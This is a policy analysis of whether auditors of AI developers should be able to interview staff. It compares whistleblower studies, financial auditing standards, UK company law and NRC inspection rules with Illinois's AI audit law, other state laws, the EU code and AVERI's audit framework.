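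One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. Some obstacles also threatened anonymity. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), the working paper for the study, describes an "anonymous" email hotline that accepted messages only from employees' company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the telephone told Soltes he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

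Of the companies, 13% discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct. The estimated probability of doing so rose from 10% for companies with one recent violation to 17% for those with three. A company might want names because they make a complaint easier to investigate, but discouraging anonymity also makes it harder for frightened employees to come forward.

Companies did much better once an inquiry got through. About 90% replied in time, which is strong evidence that hotlines are more than decoration. Their answers were less reassuring. On the car park, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One called it a way to be "a good steward to the community", while another said its rules on bribery and lobbying specifically prohibited it.

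Soltes had planned to report by telephone as well, but dropped the idea partly because so much depended on the person who wrote down the call. An auditor's written questions carry the same risk if they pass through a company contact. Soltes found that replies about the invoices were more likely to treat the matter as serious when a named person had signed the reply (18% against 4%). People may take more care over an answer that carries their name, or companies may give serious matters to named staff. Either way, an auditor who has to accept written answers should ask who wrote them.

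Soltes tested only the first stage of what happens to a report and never followed up, so he could not tell whether a company that replied politely would have investigated. He sampled large companies, which tend to have staff who specialise in compliance, and used only web forms and email. Because he made up the inquiries, he could not measure how many real employees use a hotline or would rather talk to an outsider. He does cite an SEC figure that 83% of the people who took allegations to its whistleblower hotline had first raised them inside the company.

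Soltes also points out that checking whether a hotline works falls outside an auditor's traditional duties. An auditor of an AI developer could easily add this check by sending a test message to the channel for safety concerns, with permission from someone who doesn't run the channel, and timing the reply. The auditor could then ask a few engineers whether they knew the channel existed.

### What the number of reports indicates

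An auditor who may not interview staff freely might instead ask how many concerns they have raised, and could misread a high number as a sign of more problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The study covered nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs internal whistleblowing systems for its clients.

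Stubben and Welch summarized an earlier version of their study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). A company whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more employee reports to regulators.

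Stubben and Welch think the reports let managers deal with problems before they grow. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Some other results also fit this explanation. Among larger companies, those with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, and so did companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation. The study shows that companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits, but not how many lawsuits a company would avoid by encouraging more reports.

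Auditors can use this pattern without knowing what causes it. If an AI developer says that its staff raised no safety concerns last year, the auditor should not take this as evidence that there were none to raise. Staff may have been afraid to speak up, or may never have heard of the reporting channel. The auditor can't tell these explanations apart from the count alone, but interviewing a dozen engineers could help.

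Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, although accounting is the reason the law requires the reporting systems. About 55% concerned personnel issues such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Even a heavily used channel may therefore produce few reports on the subject an auditor is examining. Stubben and Welch could not read the text of the reports, so they could not judge how many were accurate or how many would have been useful to an auditor.

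### Individual cases

A company can also fail to act on what its staff report. At the bank Wells Fargo, employees called the hotline many times to report that colleagues were creating fraudulent customer accounts. According to Soltes, who draws on the bank's own account from 2017, its officers took no steps to follow up. The failure lay with the people responsible for acting on the reports, rather than in the kind of staff silence that Morrison and Milliken describe.

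In a trade magazine, a forensic audit manager at ADT, a security-systems company, described a similar failure. The company's hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but before 2014 nobody investigated them properly or exchanged information about them with other departments. During one investigation, his team found more than seven calls over two years that could have led them to a scheme much earlier. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and he thought acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

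Neither the ADT case nor the Wells Fargo case clearly required an interview. An auditor with the full list of calls could have found the pattern at ADT in an afternoon, and the same may be true of Wells Fargo. In this respect the cases support a right to read records of complaints at least as much as a right to question the people who complained. Interviews would have helped if the company had refused to hand over the list, or if the calls had left out details that only the callers could supply.

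The dispute over 21st Century Fox is an example of what only staff can tell an auditor. Accused of ignoring misconduct by a television host, the company replied that no employee had ever reported any on its hotline. People familiar with the company told the New York Times that nobody there had talked about having a hotline. The company said that the hotline had existed for more than a decade but that it had only recently begun to "highlight" it to employees. An auditor who checked only the records would have found a hotline and no complaints about the host. Asking a few ordinary employees whether they had heard of the hotline might have shown that there were no complaints because staff didn't know it existed.

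Both these cases and the statistics show that staff often know about wrongdoing before anybody outside does, and that a reporting channel can exist without doing much good. They are less consistent on how companies usually behave. The Wells Fargo case alone would suggest that hotlines are useless, whereas about 90% of the companies that Soltes tested replied to his inquiries. Both findings can be true, since a company can reply to a caller and then do nothing. But Soltes's field test is better evidence of how companies usually respond, because it began with a random sample, whereas Wells Fargo became well known because its failure was so bad.

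Choosing cases this way can make warnings from staff seem to predict failure better than they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 companies have a serious failure, and that an employee had warned about it at 9 of those 10. Employees gave similar warnings at 495 of the other 990. Somebody who studied only the failures would find a warning in 90% of them. But only 9 of the 504 companies with a warning, or about 1.8%, failed.

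The warning is still useful in this example. Of the 496 companies without one, only one failed (0.2%), so failure is about nine times as likely at a company with a warning. An auditor would be right to look into each warning without treating it as proof of danger. A company that receives such warnings all the time could also dismiss one in good faith and be unlucky.

The selection can also make auditors look less effective than they are. If an engineer mentions a skipped check in an interview and the company quietly runs it, no scandal follows and nobody writes a case study. Studies of famous failures therefore leave out the problems that auditors prevented. The fraud statistics have the same weakness, since even a large sample of exposed frauds cannot show how many problems an auditor's questions stopped early.

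Outside assessors of AI developers could start to fill this gap by recording whether each finding first came from an interview, a document or a test, and whether the company or the assessor chose the person interviewed. Such records from a few dozen audits would show more clearly than any number of fraud cases how useful it is for assessors to choose whom they interview.

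## Rules in other industries that let auditors and inspectors question employees

Financial auditors and American nuclear inspectors both question employees under written rules. The auditors are the closer parallel to outside assessors of AI developers, because they work for private firms and the company they examine pays them. The inspectors work for the federal government and have a firmer right to speak with staff alone. The rules also differ in what happens after a refusal and who bears the consequences.

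### Access to staff in a financial audit

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) when they check a company's accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards, and national bodies publish their own editions, sometimes with changes.

ISA 210, the international standard on the terms of a financial audit, makes management responsible for giving the auditor "unrestricted access to persons within the entity" (quoted from the British edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 210 (Revised June 2016)*, 2016). The auditor determines which persons it needs. *Agreeing the terms of audit engagements*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says an audit can comply with the International Standards on Auditing only if management accepts this responsibility. A company therefore can't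 restrict its auditor to a pre-approved list of interviewees and still get a standard audit, unless the list includes everyone the auditor needs.

The phrase does not expressly bar managers from sitting in on interviews, and it binds management rather than individual employees. An accounts clerk who declined to talk would create a problem between her employer and the auditor, but she would not have broken the standard herself.

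The revised international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to ask management and "other appropriate individuals" whether they know of any actual, suspected or alleged fraud. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) reproduces the international text, which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The guidance with the standard explains that managers' answers are not enough because, although managers can tell an auditor useful things about fraud by employees, asking them is unlikely to reveal fraud by management.

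The guidance also suggests questioning other people, such as operating staff with no direct part in financial reporting, employees at different levels of authority, and those who process complex or unusual transactions or supervise that work. At an AI developer, the operating staff would be the engineers who run training or the people who handle monitoring alerts.

But these are only examples. The binding requirement lets the auditor judge who is "appropriate", so an auditor who questioned the compliance officer and the company's lawyer, but nobody below them, might still comply. Auditors have less discretion over journal entries, the individual records from which a company builds its accounts. They must ask people involved in financial reporting whether they know of anything improper or unusual in how the company processes those entries.

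Several other requirements make the interviews more useful. If managers and staff give inconsistent answers, the auditor must investigate. The auditor may not design its work to favour evidence that supports management, and it must make some procedures unpredictable. This last requirement resembles, in milder form, the surprise audits that ACFE associated with smaller losses. The guidance also suggests that questions may work best in a discussion led by senior members of the audit team, who can probe and ask for clarification. Written questions sent through a company contact would lose most of that advantage.

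The revised standard also requires auditors to examine the company's whistleblower programme, if it has one, including how management deals with the allegations it receives. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) lists this as a new requirement. The guidance suggests that auditors check the programme's files for tips that nobody is investigating, which could have exposed the scheme at ADT years earlier. It doesn't suggest sending test messages, as Soltes did, so an auditor could review a hotline's records without discovering that the phone line doesn't work.

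What an employee tells a financial auditor may reach management. Under ISA 240, an allegation of fraud counts as suspected fraud, which the auditor must normally report to an appropriate level of management. If the suspicion concerns managers, the auditor must also report it to those who oversee them, usually the board. The requirement does not mention the name of the person who raised the matter, but in a team of four, a manager could probably guess who it was.

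This rule is a poor model for interviews about safety at an AI developer, where the employee may worry most about what her manager hears. The rule exists because management has to correct the accounts and stop the fraud. An AI auditor has a similar need to inform management, since a developer can't fix a skipped safety check it doesn't know about. The auditor could wait to report the problem until she finds a log that confirms it, so that the report no longer points to the employee who spoke.

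### Why management's written word is not enough

Near the end of an audit, the company's management signs a letter confirming certain facts. Auditors call these statements written representations, and they correspond to an AI developer's attestations. The auditor needs them because some facts are hard to establish in any other way. For example, an auditor can't tell from the documents it has received whether management has handed over all the relevant ones, so it has to ask.

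However, ISA 580 states that written representations are not sufficient evidence on their own about any of the matters they cover (New Zealand edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011)). Even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence that the auditor has to gather. According to its *Basis for Conclusions*, the IAASB started revising the standard in 2004 partly because of concerns that auditors were relying too heavily on such letters.

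Managers who sign written statements for auditors are often the people whose conduct is in question, so it makes sense to treat their word as one piece of evidence among several. They may also sign in good faith about things they know only second-hand. ISA 580 recognises that managers may consult specialists, such as staff engineers, before they sign. An auditor who can talk to the same engineers can find out whether the signed statement left out anything they told the managers.

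If management's letter contradicts other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the contradiction. If it can't, it must reconsider how far to trust management's competence and integrity, and how that affects the reliability of management's other statements. If an equivalent standard covered AI safety, an auditor would have to do the same when an engineer said a check never ran after management had confirmed in writing that it did.

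In the New Zealand edition, those in charge must also confirm in the letter that they gave the auditor all the information and access they agreed to. Directors who had blocked an interview could not honestly confirm this. If those in charge refuse to confirm it, or if the auditor doubts their integrity enough to distrust their confirmation, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

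In a financial audit, the company's statement adds to the evidence, but the auditor can give weight to an employee's account without that statement. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, whether an employee's account gets published can depend on the company's statement.

### What a financial auditor does after a refusal

If a finance director refuses to let the auditor speak to the staff who count stock in a warehouse, the auditor must do more than note the refusal. The refusal limits the scope of the audit, and ISA 705 sets out how the auditor must respond. The steps are given in the South African edition, IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*.

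1. If the restriction is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor asks management to lift it.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells those who oversee management and looks for other ways to get the evidence. It might count the stock itself.
3. If the other evidence is sufficient, there is no scope limitation, and the auditor can give an ordinary opinion.
4. If the evidence is insufficient, and undetected errors could be material (large enough to matter) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. It states that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter.
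5. If undetected errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where it can. Where it can't, it disclaims an opinion, which means it states that it does not express one.

Errors are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items in the accounts, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures essential to understanding them. In a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must also explain why it could not get the evidence, so readers can see that some was missing.

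Readers learn less from a withdrawal, because there may be no report. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell those who oversee management about any errors it found that would have changed its opinion, but outsiders may learn only that the company has a new auditor. An AI developer would probably prefer an assessor to leave quietly, so a contract that allows withdrawal should also let the assessor explain it publicly.

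A refusal alone never produces an adverse opinion, in which the auditor states that the accounts are wrong. ISA 705 requires sufficient evidence of errors that are both material and pervasive before an auditor can give one. The adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues propose goes further by treating a refusal as evidence of a problem. Financial auditors are more cautious because a missing interview doesn't prove that anything is wrong, and a company may have refused for a foolish reason, such as irritation at a long list of questions.

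The argument for going further is that a disclaimer may be of little help to someone deciding whether to use an AI system, because it tells them only that the auditor could not find out. An adverse inference at least prevents the company from gaining by its refusal, but it risks condemning a safe system. As a middle course, the auditor could issue a disclaimer, and the regulator or customer could treat it as a reason to wait.

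Under the third step, a company can also refuse an interview without affecting the auditor's opinion if documents or tests provide enough evidence. That is sensible for a warehouse, where an auditor can count boxes, but riskier for a safety check, where the form may not show what happened. An auditor of an AI developer would therefore have to consider whether a document can replace the missing interview.

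Qualifying or withholding an opinion puts pressure on a company only if somebody wants the opinion. A company whose investors or lenders expect audited accounts will be reluctant to force its auditor to issue a qualified opinion. Auditors also take a risk, because those who expose a fraud often lose the client. A written standard helps because a replacement auditor would have to follow the same steps. An AI developer that doesn't need an opinion from its assessor loses little when the assessor withholds one, apart from some bad publicity.

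### A legal duty to answer the auditor

In Britain, *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) lets an auditor require any officer or employee of the company to provide whatever information or explanations the auditor thinks necessary for its duties. The right also covers former staff who held their posts at the time in question, so dismissing an employee doesn't stop the auditor from questioning her. Staff of the company's British subsidiaries are covered too.

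This is the most useful precedent for people who want AI auditors to have a similar right, because Parliament gave the power to private firms without making them state inspectors. The auditor also decides which explanations it needs, so neither the company nor the employee can refuse to answer by saying the question is unimportant.

The right also serves only the auditor's duties, which concern the accounts, so it would not help an auditor find out whether a product was safe. It does not cover contractors as such, unless they hold or are accountable for the company's books. A law for AI developers that copied its list of who can be questioned could leave out many of the people who label data or write test questions.

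Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor a materially misleading answer, spoken or written, punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is also a crime, but the penalty is only a fine, and a person has a defence if it was not reasonably practicable to provide the information. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction.

Because the penalty for lying is heavier than the penalty for silence, a frightened employee has some reason to say nothing rather than lie. Silence is better for the auditor, who at least learns where to look. But a small fine on the employee does little to deter a company that wants her to stay silent, especially if the company is willing to pay it.

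Section 499 also gives the employee some protection. Prosecutors may not use her answer as evidence against her in a criminal case, except in one about misleading the auditor. She can admit that she entered a false figure, for example, with less fear that her admission will be used to convict her. She also doesn't have to disclose anything covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. Neither section stops her employer from punishing her for what she told the auditor, although she can reply that the law required her to answer.

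These powers may not achieve much in practice. The ICAEW opinion piece *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* compares the enforcement of these sections to Monty Python's dead parrot. It argues that the two-year maximum sentence is far too low, given that shoplifting goods worth more than £200 carries a maximum of seven years. It also points out that the American SEC successfully pursues managers who mislead auditors, so it is possible to bring such cases.

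The limit on using answers as evidence does not apply to a prosecution for misleading the auditor, so the same article's description of it as a "get out of jail free" card for people who mislead auditors seems mistaken, or at least overstated. The limit might let someone admit a separate fraud without the admission being evidence of it, but investigators could still use other evidence. A similar limit looks attractive for AI audits, because an auditor would usually rather know that a check didn't run than preserve the chance of convicting the engineer who skipped it.

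The duty to answer may be useful even without convictions, because staff may answer knowing they have to, and nobody counts the interviews that went smoothly. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the auditor must also report if it has not been able to get all the information it needs. Since prosecutions are so rare, companies probably worry more about what the auditor will write than about being prosecuted.

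### How nuclear inspectors reach plant workers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and stations inspectors at them. The NRC's rule *Inspections* (2014) requires plants to give these resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety requirements. It also requires plants to give them a rent-free office where others cannot see or overhear them.

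Anthropic and OpenAI likewise compared embedded assessors with employees when they promised to admit them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this comparison for its inspectors after commenters on a draft rule recommended wording that stressed equivalence with plant employees, according to the NRC's response to the comments. Plants and inspectors could still disagree about what the wording meant. In October 1979, Wisconsin Electric Power Company wrote that an inspector had questioned the procedures at its Point Beach plant under this rule. The NRC held that inspectors must have immediate, unescorted access to at least some areas of a plant.

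At power reactors, staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The rule addresses a problem any embedded assessor would have, since needing an escort from the front desk gives staff time to prepare. As of May 2026, Part 53, a newer set of NRC regulations, repeated both this ban and the requirement to give inspectors the same access as employees, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

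Separate rules govern inspectors' access to buildings and to workers. *Consultation with workers during inspections*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, lets inspectors consult workers privately about radiation protection and other matters under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations and licences, to the extent the inspectors think necessary for a thorough inspection. Neither the plant nor the workers' representatives choose whom the inspector sees.

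According to the NRC, a plant's representatives may accompany inspectors during an inspection, except when the inspectors consult privately with workers. This prevents escorts from overhearing interviews. An AI developer could easily adopt the same rule by having the escort wait outside the door.

Workers can also raise concerns without being asked. During an inspection, any worker may privately tell the inspectors, orally or in writing, about a past or present condition that she has reason to believe caused or contributed to a violation or an unnecessary exposure to radiation. Because an inspector is permanently on site and there is a soundproof office to talk in, she may not need to send an email that her employer could find.

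Nobody has to submit to an interview with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) without a subpoena, a formal order to appear, as the NRC acknowledged in a rulemaking paper. Inspectors first ask questions in private, and most cases presumably go no further. If the matter is serious and a witness refuses to talk, the agency can order her to appear, which a private auditor working under a contract could not do.

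### Lawyers in the interview room

Under federal law, anyone an agency compels to appear may bring a lawyer to accompany, represent and advise them. This right caused problems for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because the witness's lawyer sometimes represented others as well.

If one lawyer, paid by the plant, represents both the company and six of its operators in an investigation, the lawyer learns from the first interview what the investigators are asking and how the first operator replied, and can prepare the other five. An operator who blames her manager must do so in front of the company's lawyer. But she may not be able to afford another lawyer, and a careless answer could end her career.

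In several cases, employers had tried to send a management representative to interviews held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC wrote in its proposed rule that it had found it difficult to conduct interviews free of outside influences, though it accepted that management had a legitimate interest in investigations. In January 1990 it adopted a rule that let its officials exclude a lawyer who represented several interests from an interview under subpoena. The official needed only a "reasonable basis" to believe that the lawyer's presence might obstruct, impede or impair the investigation.

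An organisation of reactor operators and others challenged the rule in court. On 23 July 1991, a panel of three federal appeal judges on the D.C. Circuit struck down the provision in *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the opinion. According to the NRC's account of the decision, the court held that the test was not rigorous enough to justify interfering with a witness's right to counsel.

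That December the NRC withdrew the old provision and proposed a replacement. Under the replacement, the official must have "concrete evidence" that the presence of a lawyer with multiple interests would obstruct and impede the investigation, and must first consult the agency's lawyers. The official has five working days to give the witness written reasons. The witness can appeal and obtain an automatic stay, according to CustomsMobile.

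Concrete evidence is hard to get before an interview. Investigators may strongly suspect that a lawyer will repeat one witness's answers to the next, but a suspicion based only on who pays the lawyer would probably not count as concrete evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission will therefore usually have to accept a shared lawyer, though it can exclude one in a flagrant case.

The decision is about a lawyer whom the witness wants in the room, and it gives an employer no general right to send its own lawyer to listen. A rule on private interviews at AI developers should exclude lawyers who act for the company but let the employee bring one who acts only for her. If the auditor or a public fund paid for that lawyer, fewer employees would have to rely on the company's. The cost would be modest for ten interviews, but having a lawyer present could make an informal chat feel like a police interview.

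A developer and an auditor could also agree to all this in a contract. The right to a lawyer in the American case belongs to witnesses whom an agency compels to appear, and an auditor with only a contract cannot compel anyone to appear. The company could promise not to send a lawyer. An employee who worries about breaking her confidentiality agreement may still want her own lawyer, and she would probably tell the auditor less if the auditor turned that lawyer away.

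### How the rules compare

A government inspector can rely on the licence to secure access. The NRC's access rules, for example, bind every licensed plant, so a plant that shuts inspectors out breaks the rules it operates under. A financial auditor relies on the company's need for a clean opinion and, in Britain, on the threat of prosecution. The table shows who holds the right under each provision and compares the provisions on the five parts of an access right.

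| | International auditing standards | UK Companies Act, sections 499 and 501 | NRC inspection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | A private auditor, under the terms of the audit | A private auditor, under a statute | A state agency |
| Who chooses the interviewees | The auditor | The auditor | The inspector; workers may also come forward |
| Who is present | Access is "unrestricted", with no express right to privacy | No provision | No company representative in private consultations; a lawyer may attend an interview under subpoena |
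| What the overseer may publish | Its opinion, with reasons for any missing evidence | The auditor must report if it could not get the information it needed | Not covered by the access and interview rules |
| How the employee is protected | Suspected fraud normally goes to management, though not necessarily the employee's name | Limits on using her answers in criminal cases; legal privilege | Private contact with inspectors; the right to a lawyer under subpoena |
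| What follows a refusal | Other evidence, or else a qualified opinion, withdrawal or a disclaimer | A fine for the person who refuses, or an injunction | A breach of the rules if the plant denies access; a possible subpoena if a worker declines |

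## What AI laws and proposed audit standards say about staff interviews

A law can require an AI developer to hire an auditor without giving the auditor any right to speak to the developer's engineers. Illinois was the first American state to require such audits, while California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Europe has a code of practice that developers can choose to sign, and several large American developers have made a voluntary promise at the White House. Researchers and evaluators have proposed more specific terms for interviews, but no developer has to follow them.

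### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and earned more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The audits start on 1 January 2028, and developers must publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

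The Act also requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover the company's cybersecurity, its internal governance, the risks of using its own models internally, and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes "are actually operating as intended".

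That aim is a good argument for interviews, because staff may know that a check recorded as complete was only half finished. But Cooley's description is a lawyer's interpretation of the Act, and a developer could reply that its logs and completed forms are enough.

LegiScan's summary of the Act lists "access, reporting, retention, and publication requirements for audit results" and does not mention interviews. "Access" here could refer to what the auditor may see at the company or to who may see the finished audit. An auditor who wanted to insist on meeting a particular engineer would need a clause that covers people as well as records.

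The Act may let auditors get such a clause from auditing standards instead. The audits must follow accepted standards, according to Hooper Lundy, another law firm. In financial auditing, the auditor's "unrestricted access to persons" comes from a professional standard, ISA 210, so an AI auditor could argue that any accepted standard has to include something similar. But ISA 210 covers audits of accounts, and AI has no equally established standard. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent". They call AEF-1 the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, and the requirements they cite from it concern conflicts of interest, payment and the terms of access.

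The number of staff an auditor meets could therefore depend on the standard chosen. The developer hires the auditor and might prefer one who usually conducts few interviews. Brundage and colleagues want standardised contracts partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors in this way.

Confidentiality could also limit interviews. Legislators amended the Illinois bill after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI raised concerns. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified who can be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Forbidding auditors to repeat trade secrets would not limit what staff could tell them, but letting the company withhold trade secrets from auditors would limit interviews much more, because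 almost any conversation about training could involve one.

### What a refusal could cost

Under the Illinois Act, a developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these penalties. Private parties, including an auditor whom a developer kept away from an engineer, have no right to sue under the Act, but the auditor could report the developer to the attorney general.

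The attorney general would then have to show that the refusal broke one of the Act's requirements. A violation would be easy to show if the company had hired no auditor, but much harder if it had hired one, handed over thousands of documents and refused three interviews.

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million it risks in fines for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months and including interviews across the company would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped one could save roughly as much as it risked. The larger penalty for later violations and the bad publicity would probably deter most companies from skipping the audit, but they are weaker deterrents against refusing an awkward interview, since the public may never hear about the refusal.

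Federal rules could also replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, must list any federal requirements that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. A developer could then satisfy the Illinois requirement by complying with the federal one. If Congress passed an audit law that did not cover interviews and Illinois accepted it as equivalent, auditors could lose whatever access to staff the Illinois Act gave them.

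### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Illinois took most of its Act from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to the three states and calls the mandatory audit Illinois's most notable addition. The shared requirements cover safety frameworks, transparency reports and the reporting of serious incidents. A developer can meet them by publishing documents and notifying officials, without giving outsiders access to its offices.

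An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate and since amended, went a little further towards outside checking. It required the developer's safety protocol to be detailed enough for the company "or a third party to readily ascertain" whether anyone had departed from it. The company also had to name senior personnel responsible for compliance.

A clear protocol would help an auditor, because she can't check compliance with a vague one. But she would still need evidence of what staff did. Naming a senior manager gives her someone to ask, but that manager may be among the last to hear that an engineer skipped a check.

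States can sometimes use older laws to question employees. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. In American civil cases, each side can usually question the other's employees under oath before trial, so lawyers may be able to question engineers whom no auditor was allowed to meet. But lawsuits are slow and usually follow harm, while audits are meant to find problems early. Employees are also likely to be more guarded with lawyers suing their employer than with an auditor trying to understand how a system works.

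### The European code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. MINT Research takes this description from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers.

An evaluator who wants to interview staff could use all three nouns. If she can't find out from documents how staff handle monitoring alerts, she can say that her information is inadequate and ask to speak to them. The developer can respond by sending her a longer document instead. Either side could be right about what is "adequate", so the outcome depends heavily on who decides. If the evaluator has to accept the developer's view, she can ask for interviews but has little power to get them.

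Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that rules such as the Illinois Act and the European code require audits to be secure and private but offer little guidance on how to achieve this. She wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep, secure access.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide, but the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

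OpenAI says it agreed under the Accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This could mean only testing whether the software that monitors AI agents catches bad behaviour. It could also include checking whether anybody acts on the alerts, which an auditor could learn by talking to the people who receive them. A promise of an auditor also doesn't settle who picks the interviewees or what happens when the company declines a request.

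OpenAI's conduct is the best available guide to how a signatory interprets the Accord. In November 2026 it presented its agreements with four assessors as supporting its commitments under the Accord, although its terms let it control which employees some of them could question. thezvi considers it plausible that these agreements satisfy the Accord, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge. If he is right about the Accord, a company can comply with it without letting auditors choose any of the employees they interview.

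A financial auditor who is refused an interview has to raise the refusal with the people who oversee management. At an AI developer, a board committee of independent directors could fill that role. For this to work, the auditor would need a right to approach the committee directly, and the committee would need directors willing to overrule the executives who appointed the staff in question.

A voluntary promise can still have some effect, because if two signatories let auditors speak to anyone, a third that refused would have to explain why to journalists and customers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

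### AVERI's framework

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is AVERI's founding framework and covers interviews in much more detail than the descriptions of any of these laws. Miles Brundage leads AVERI and previously led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of the companies' models.

The table shows the interviews at each of the framework's four assurance levels, along with January 2026 estimates of what each kind of audit would cost and when it might become practical.

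| Level of assurance | Length | Interviews | Estimated cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| Moderate | Several months or more | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years | All relevant personnel | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
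| Very high | Continuous | Staff at short notice, by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor providing moderate assurance still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the areas it examines are typical of the rest.

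The two highest levels depend on technology that developers would have to build. High assurance requires logs whose origin an auditor can verify cryptographically, and very high assurance adds checks on the computing hardware. But interviewing all relevant personnel requires no new technology, so a legislature or a developer could apply the high-assurance interview rules to a moderate audit now, without waiting until 2027. The company would have to accept more disruption and more risk to its secrets.

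The framework's list of possible evidence includes structured interviews about how processes work in practice, conversations with the people who run a particular process, and interviews with executives and board members. It also extends beyond formal interviews to casual conversations, attendance at meetings, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish.

A walkthrough could be especially informative at an AI developer. The auditor might ask to watch an employee handle the next ten monitoring alerts. She would see which alerts the employee opens, how long each takes and where the written procedure no longer matches the software. This depends less on memory than an interview does, although anyone would work more carefully while an auditor watched. Attending a team meeting would also let the auditor hear from people she would never have thought to interview.

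Brundage and colleagues say auditors "may also need" interviews to verify information or to explore topics that the company has documented poorly. This is weaker than ISA 210, under which management must accept the auditor's access to staff before the audit begins. The word "may" is reasonable for a narrow test of a model, but a company could quote it to argue that its documents are good enough.

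They are firmer about auditors' working conditions. Auditors should get enough time for interviews, prompt answers to follow-up questions and quick access to relevant staff after significant changes. An independent mediator should rapidly resolve any dispute between the company and the auditor over a request, because the developer may release the model, or a relevant engineer may take another job, while the two sides argue.

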